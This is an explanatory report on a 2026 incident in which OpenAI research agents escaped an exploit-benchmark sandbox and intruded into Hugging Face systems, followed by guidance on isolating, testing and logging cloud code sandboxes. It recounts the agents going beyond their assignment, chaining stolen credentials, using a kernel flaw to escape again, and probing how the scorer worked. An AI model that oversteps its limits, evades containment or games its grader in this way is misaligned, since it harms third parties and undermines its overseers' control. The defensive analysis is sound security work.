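Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's count of about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators recovered the actions from the agent's logs on the outside sandbox and matched them to commands, test submissions and Hugging Face's own records.

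The number is therefore a count of the steps that Hugging Face could recover, not of successful break-ins or everything the agents did. It excludes the messages the agents exchanged on OpenAI's server. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The three, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices.

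Hugging Face's accompanying replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks this down by day. The agents took 4,914 actions (28%) on 9 and 10 July, before they had entered Hugging Face's systems, and another 7,677 on 11 July, a Saturday.

### How stolen credentials widened the attack

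The agents moved beyond one worker mainly by collecting credentials, each of which led to a system that held more. Control of that worker alone would not have given them access to Hugging Face's source code or its other clusters.

| Credential | Where agents found it | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| User tokens | Public internet | The ability to upload datasets |
| Temporary node credentials | The metadata service | The node's identity, and a way to request other tokens |
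| A shared connector's account | The cluster's stored secrets | Administrator access beyond the first worker |
| A key to the company's private network | The cluster's stored secrets | A route to internal machines and source code |
| A signing key | The cluster's stored secrets | The ability to make valid tokens for private data |

Wiz had taken the same route to a node's credentials two years earlier, but Hugging Face's fixes evidently didn't cover these workers. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked all pods in the cluster from reaching the metadata service only after the July intrusion.

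A configuration mistake had put the connector's account in a Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights, far more than it needed. noze reports that this one credential gave administrator access to several clusters. OpenAI describes a narrower result, with administrator-level access to one cluster and a powerful new pod in another. In either case, in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in a single pod to controlling machines in more than one cluster.

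The sandbox at Modal had no direct route to Hugging Face's cluster, but the agents used the private-network key to connect the sandbox to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN). They could then reach code repositories that Hugging Face had closed to outside connections. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, says the agents did not exploit a flaw in it. The key was reusable and was stored with 135 others. Tailscale recommends keeping such keys in a credential broker, a product it also sells.

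Tailscale says the agents added 181 machines to the VPN during the intrusion, while noze says they reached 181 machines that were already on it.

### Which barriers held

Narrow permissions stopped at least one agent. It had obtained a node's temporary credentials, but they covered only that node and its pod, so Kubernetes denied its request for the cluster's secrets. Other agents got past this point because they had found more powerful credentials.

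The agents also failed to get a change into Hugging Face's software. OpenAI reports that one modified a private repository and proposed a change, which set off an automated test. The change was never merged, and its branch no longer exists. That may be why Hugging Face's review, as noze summarises it, found no unauthorised commits or branches, even though the agents had permission to make them.

Hugging Face found that its public models, datasets and packages were unaffected. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain material related to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar test.

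Secondary accounts disagree about whether the agents reached the production database, partly because Hugging Face has more than one. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents read one of them, an internal database belonging to the dataset service, but didn't write to it. The only customer records they read there concerned search queries. OpenAI says agents also stole credentials for production databases and mapped the machines that ran them. Neither company has reported a breach of Hugging Face's main database.

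According to noze, network records also ruled out bulk copying from the dataset service's database. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly cautions that finding no bulk copying in the logs doesn't prove that no data got out.

### How the companies found each other

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but said the company didn't know which model was involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected.

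The agents' activity at OpenAI went on for several more days. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a machine running Artifactory. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how the agents then took cloud credentials from the metadata service and gained control of a cluster. They also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud vault.

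In a separate test the same day, agents running another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left on the package server, where anyone on the network could read it. They used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI says none of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. An alert about unusual requests finally led the company to stop ExploitGym.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and the companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and published its full report on 26 August.

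### A bad network or a dangerous model

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) argues that any security engineer would recognise the incident as a failure to segregate systems. OpenAI placed a server with internet access where every agent could reach it, and many agents used the same login. Horatau thinks OpenAI should have assumed the sandbox would eventually fail, as web browser designers do with theirs.

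The agents needed packages, but the server supplying them didn't need internet access while the agents were using it. OpenAI could have downloaded the packages beforehand and put them on a read-only server with no outside connection. Some installations would have failed because a package was missing, but that seems a minor drawback when testing models on their ability to break into computers. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment, which suggests it wasn't essential.

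OpenAI accepts that its controls were too weak, but emphasizes the models' capabilities more. There is also good evidence that those capabilities mattered. Willison notes that Artifactory's release notes credit OpenAI for eight vulnerabilities. The agents also got out again about a day after testing resumed, even though OpenAI had just rebuilt the server and blocked the earlier flaw. A less capable model would probably have stayed inside the same badly designed network.

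The attack also depended on ordinary weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and an account with too many permissions. A skilled human attacker might have exploited them too, though probably not as quickly or with hundreds of helpers.

Why the models attacked another company is a separate question from how they were able to. OpenAI had trained the model that did most of the damage to be highly persistent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. They think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted the answers.

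OpenAI may have helped teach the main model to look for a network route in July by leaving one open in May and June. OpenAI says that the model trained while agents could use the accidental message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. Its training had also sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and using tools they weren't supposed to have.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is plausible if the controls are patches to a connected server, because a capable model may find another flaw. Disconnecting the server from the internet is a more lasting fix, since a flaw in Artifactory can't give a model internet access if Artifactory has none. But this alone wouldn't have been enough in every research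 job, because some also had WebCache.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from these research jobs and required each one to run in a microVM. It cut the private links to WebCache, stopped jobs from creating internet-facing entry points, and removed Artifactory.

OpenAI's longer-term design lets research clusters contact only a short list of approved destinations. OpenAI bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet directly or through another service. These jobs have two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, so that a mistake in one layer isn't enough to let traffic out. The design is also meant to prevent a compromised job from changing its own network limits. In August, OpenAI said some of these changes were still in progress.

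High-risk jobs can still use a cached internet service when a task needs it. This is a sensible compromise, but it again puts a shared service between hostile code and the outside world. The service has to isolate its users from each other and resist attack from any of them, which Artifactory failed to do.

OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Responders must now pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, they would presumably have paused the activity that triggered the 27 June alert.

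Besides blocking the metadata service, Hugging Face closed the flaws in its data-processing service, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It put stricter checks on what could run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. According to noze, several security tools had produced warnings during the intrusion, but nobody had given them a high enough priority.

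### How this differed from a consumer assistant

The model using the sales spreadsheet's sandbox would be very different from the ones OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also left out the usual system prompts and the second model that can review risky actions. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than customers can buy.

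In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, Codex, and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its former level. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products, so it isn't evidence that anyone can escape from ChatGPT's sandbox.

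But those safeguards apply to OpenAI's models, not to every program that runs in its sandboxes, so a malicious user can still ask the assistant to run an attack written elsewhere. ChatGPT's package proxy therefore has to withstand hostile code even if the assistant would never attack it.

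## Who is responsible for the limits, and how they are tested

In the July incident, OpenAI ran the agents, the sandboxes and the network, so it was responsible for setting the limits. A company that rents hosted sandboxes shares that responsibility with the provider. The provider builds the sandbox and offers a few network settings, and the customer picks one and attaches a role. Each can then blame the other if a script sends out the sales figures.

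AWS leaves most of the decisions to customers. According to AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration*, anyone who creates a custom Code Interpreter through the API must choose Public, Sandbox or VPC mode. In a statement that BeyondTrust (2026) reproduces, AWS called Public mode ideal for development and testing, and Sandbox mode ideal for production work on data in S3. There is a good case for this arrangement, because customers' needs differ and AWS can't know whether a particular job has to reach a database.

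BeyondTrust replies that a customer who picks a mode called Sandbox reasonably expects isolation. It also points out that customers can easily attach a role with too many permissions. Code Interpreter can use any role that trusts the AgentCore service, including one the customer made for AgentCore's gateway. The gateway may need to read stored passwords, but Code Interpreter does not.

AWS's own material can mislead customers. An example in its documentation creates an interpreter with both Public mode and an execution role. This is convenient for a first try, but it gives hostile code credentials and an easy way to send them out. A customer who follows AWS's statement and uses Sandbox mode in production will fail AWS's compliance rule, which accepts only VPC mode.

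Old descriptions can also remain in other companies' products. Alchemy is a tool that creates cloud resources from code. Its *AWS.BedrockAgentCore reference* labels the sandboxed interpreter "no network egress", whereas AWS describes limited access that includes S3. Alchemy's example leaves the settings empty, so the tool apparently applies a default where AWS wanted the customer to choose.

BeyondTrust's private report led AWS to rewrite its description of Sandbox mode, but AWS closed the DNS route only after the findings became public. Code running in Sandbox mode could still use S3 after the fix, so customers kept the feature they had asked for. AWS never explained why it had rolled back its first fix, so the work may have been harder than it looks from outside.

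A fair division would make the provider responsible for whatever customers share and can't inspect, such as the DNS resolver and the barriers between tenants. The customer would be responsible for the role, the files and the list of destinations, because only the customer knows what the job needs. The provider should also make sure each setting does what its name suggests.

*Sandman* describes an Amazon team that first used AgentCore's Code Interpreter, which offered only one size of sandbox, didn't accept custom software images and limited how quickly the team could start and stop sessions. Because of these restrictions, the team moved to its own sandboxes on Kubernetes. It then had to enforce the network limits itself, and made two serious mistakes.

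### Six labels with nothing behind them

The first mistake left six pods with open internet access, even though they were labeled as having none. The pods belonged to a job that checked training tasks. Another 2,540 pods with the same label had the network rules that these six lacked.

Somebody reviewing the configuration would have seen 2,546 correct labels. Even a live spot check would probably have missed the problem. If an auditor had tested 100 of those pods at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about

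1 − (1 − 100/2,546)⁶ ≈ 21%.

*Sandman* now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. After this change, the team's tests of ordinary connections and DNS lookups passed.

The second mistake was leaving the command interface without a password, which let an unrelated pod run commands in the sandboxes. In a sandbox that grades a model's work, an intruder could have changed the files and therefore the model's reward. The gap affected all 122 training runs the team studied in October 2026, which used 3.1 million sandboxes. The team observed no misuse, but it can't rule it out because it kept no request logs and did not investigate past use.

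The team added a token for each sandbox and wrote rules that let only the training job and the local node connect. Short-lived setup containers install the inbound and outbound rules before the model's code starts, and that code can't change the rules.

The rules add about a second and a half to the median time for creating one sandbox. When the team requested 10,000 sandboxes at once, half were ready after 154 seconds with the rules and after 100 to 104 seconds without them. Both delays are noticeable, but the delay for one sandbox seems acceptable for a user waiting for an analysis of the sales file.

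Pods without the outbound rules can still get session tokens from the metadata service because the cluster's hop limit is 2. The team deliberately didn't test whether those pods could then get credentials.

### Checks before the work starts

The start-up check in *Arctic-SWE* would catch that kind of gap because it covers the ordinary metadata address, a separate address that serves container credentials, and an IPv6 address.

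*Arctic-SWE* describes how the team learned from a different control to check the result instead of trusting the setup. A script was supposed to delete each project's version history, which might contain the answer, but it could fail without stopping the run. One training run went through 240 steps before the team noticed that the history was still there. The team now checks that the history has been deleted.

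The audit also tested agents with both the history and the network open. They succeeded in 39 of 60 trials, and 19 of those successes used a shortcut. In most of the 19, the agent took the fix from the history, and in seven it fetched outside code over the network. The audit found no such shortcuts when the sandboxes were isolated. This is evidence that the restrictions worked in practice, although the start-up check covers only the metadata service, not outside DNS or neighbouring sandboxes.

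Davidovich and colleagues ran a broader set of checks in *Permission Denied*. Before each agent started, their software tried the forbidden operations directly, then tried workarounds such as connecting to a numerical address, using a different port or starting a second program to make the request. It also checked that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, the researchers replaced the sandbox, so a setup fault could not count against the agent or let it run without restrictions.

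Checking permitted operations matters because a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass every test that forbidden routes are blocked. Restrictions can also break legitimate work in less obvious ways. *Sandman* examined 500 reference solutions and found that blocking outbound traffic changed the test verdicts on 11. *Arctic-SWE* excluded nine tasks from the same benchmark because their official tests contacted websites and timed out offline.

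The checks also need testing. *Sandman* tested its start-up probe by giving 240 sandboxes deliberately wrong declarations for two settings, and the probe rejected all of them. Neither setting concerned the network, so an operator would still want to run the same test with a missing firewall rule.

### What agents did when a rule stopped them

The strict policy in *Permission Denied* made all twelve agents less successful and more expensive, but they rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks they could still solve under the policy, the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended in a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. The share that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%.

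About a third of the 2,051 attempts with complete records were blocked at least once. Attempts that hit the network block recorded an average of 10.5 refused requests, and one recorded 171. Some of these requests were probably automatic retries by package installers. Even so, a network limit evidently has to withstand many requests from agents that are only trying to finish their work. An instruction in the prompt, or a proxy setting that programs can ignore, would have to withstand them too.

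Davidovich and colleagues say they measured the policy's drawbacks, not how well it works as security. One task needed a model from Hugging Face, which the policy blocked. For their own solution, the researchers found identical files in S3, which the policy allowed because its list of 205 domains included everything under amazonaws.com. This was a legitimate way to finish the task, but the same broad entry could let hostile code upload files to a stranger's bucket. A test that only tried forbidden domains wouldn't detect that risk.

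### A test plan for the sales sandbox

Suppose the company's sandbox should reach only api.example.com and the company's own S3 bucket, and a credential broker outside the sandbox signs the S3 requests. The tester needs their own domain and server, a second sandbox, a second account at each approved service, and a harmless file.

| Test | What the tester tries | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Fetch the exchange rate and read one sales file | Both succeed |
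| Outside DNS | Look up a fresh name under the tester's domain | The lookup fails, and the domain's server receives no query |
| Direct IP address | Connect to the tester's server by number, on several ports | Every connection fails, and the server receives nothing |
| IPv6 | Repeat the direct connection over IPv6, and request an IPv6 address for an outside name | Both fail, and the tester's servers receive nothing |
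| Metadata | Try every metadata address that the cloud uses, with and without a session token | No address answers |
| Private ranges | Connect to internal test services that normally answer | Every connection fails |
| Neighbouring sandbox | Connect from the second sandbox to the first, then send a command without the first one's token from a machine that may connect | The connection fails, and the first sandbox rejects the command |
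| Unapproved account | Upload the harmless file to the tester's second account at an approved service | The upload fails, and no file appears in the account |

The tester should monitor both the sandbox and the test server outside it. In BeyondTrust's first experiment, the connection failed inside the sandbox, but the researchers' server still received the DNS lookup. The tester should also try each forbidden route from an unrestricted machine first, because otherwise a test server that is switched off would make the sandbox look secure.

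The DNS and direct-address tests can't replace each other, because a sandbox can pass one and fail the other. Gebala's VPC sandbox blocked outside connections but still resolved outside names. A DNS firewall can block outside names but doesn't stop code from connecting directly to an IP address, according to AWS's *Network architecture*, which describes a sample design.

Some sandboxes will fail a test by design. An AgentCore sandbox with an execution role gets its credentials from the metadata service, so it can't pass the metadata test. The tester should then check what the role permits, such as whether it can read the sales file but not the payroll. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* presents VPC mode as a way to reach private databases and internal services. A customer who uses it this way should list the services the sandbox is meant to reach and test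 some that it shouldn't.

AgentCore's Sandbox mode would fail the unapproved-account test, judging by Sonrai Security's experiment with S3. AWS doesn't regard this as a fault, but a customer should know about it before uploading private files.

Customers can test whether one sandbox can reach another only by using their own sandboxes, because trying to enter another customer's would be an attack. They usually can't tell whether two of their sandboxes share a host. The provider therefore has to test the barriers between tenants, and customers have to rely on its reports or on researchers who have its permission to test.

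Providers can run the quick tests each time a sandbox starts, and can run the tests that need a second sandbox or account after every change to the network or the role. A successful test can quickly go out of date. A customer who tested AgentCore after AWS's first DNS fix, but before AWS rolled it back, would have had a correct result that was out of date within about two weeks.

The company also has to know which sandboxes it uses. On haitmg.pl, Gebala warns that scripts that list a customer's AgentCore resources don't detect the use of AWS's ready-made interpreters. AWS's compliance rule doesn't detect it either.

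### What the logs show

Tests cover only the routes the tester thought of. Logs may show what code did, if someone has turned them on. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* explains that CloudTrail, the company's main activity log, records management events by default, such as the creation of a new interpreter, but not data events or network activity events. Data events cover the use of a resource after someone has created it.

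For AgentCore, this leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know, as BeyondTrust found.

| Component | CloudTrail's default record | What data events add | Record of the commands or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime and Harness | Creation | Who ran a command, and when | AWS creates a log of commands automatically |
| Code Interpreter | Creation | Who started a session or ran code, and when | Only if the customer sets up log delivery |
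| Custom Browser | Creation | Who started a session or took control of the browser, and when | None |

The missing calls are the ones an attacker would use to take a role's credentials from an existing component. AWS's *Logging data events* notes that data events cost extra and are often numerous, which is an understandable reason for leaving them off by default. Customers can reduce the cost by recording only selected calls.

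If the customer sets up log delivery for Code Interpreter, the log includes the program's code and output. When BeyondTrust's code printed the role's credentials, they appeared in the log. Anyone who reads such a log before the credentials expire may be able to use them, so the customer has to protect the log as carefully as the sandbox.

BeyondTrust suggests an alert for commands that contain the metadata address or the path to the credentials. This takes little effort and would catch a careless attacker, but it has the same weakness as the AWS text filter that Sonrai Security bypassed.

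Google Cloud has a built-in alert that detects when an AI agent on its platform tries to fetch a token for its service account, Google's equivalent of an execution role, from the metadata server. Google rates the alert as low severity by default and advises customers to look for other suspicious activity around the same time, because the request may come from poor programming practice. That seems sensible, since legitimate software also uses the metadata server, but a busy security team may be slow to look at low-severity alerts.

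CloudTrail's data events and Google's alert can show that somebody ran code or that an agent requested a token. Neither proves that data left the sandbox or shows whether the agent was following a hostile instruction or trying to finish its task. A missing record proves even less if the customer never turned on the relevant log.

In AWS's sample design, flow logs record the IP addresses at each end of a connection, and DNS logs record the names that code looks up. Together they could reveal a DNS tunnel, but they would be much less useful for detecting an upload to a stranger's S3 bucket, because the company's own files are also in S3.

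Davidovich and colleagues had similar trouble interpreting their records of blocked actions. They had complete records for only 6,194 of 9,612 attempts, because the rest were too long to store in full. They also couldn't distinguish an agent that deliberately retried a blocked site from a package installer that retried automatically. An agent that guessed the rules and never tried a forbidden route left no record of a block.

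After each test in the plan, a company can also check whether its logs recorded the lookup, connection or upload, and whether anyone received an alert. If the tester's harmless upload succeeds but isn't logged and nobody is alerted, the company would probably miss a real data theft by the same route.
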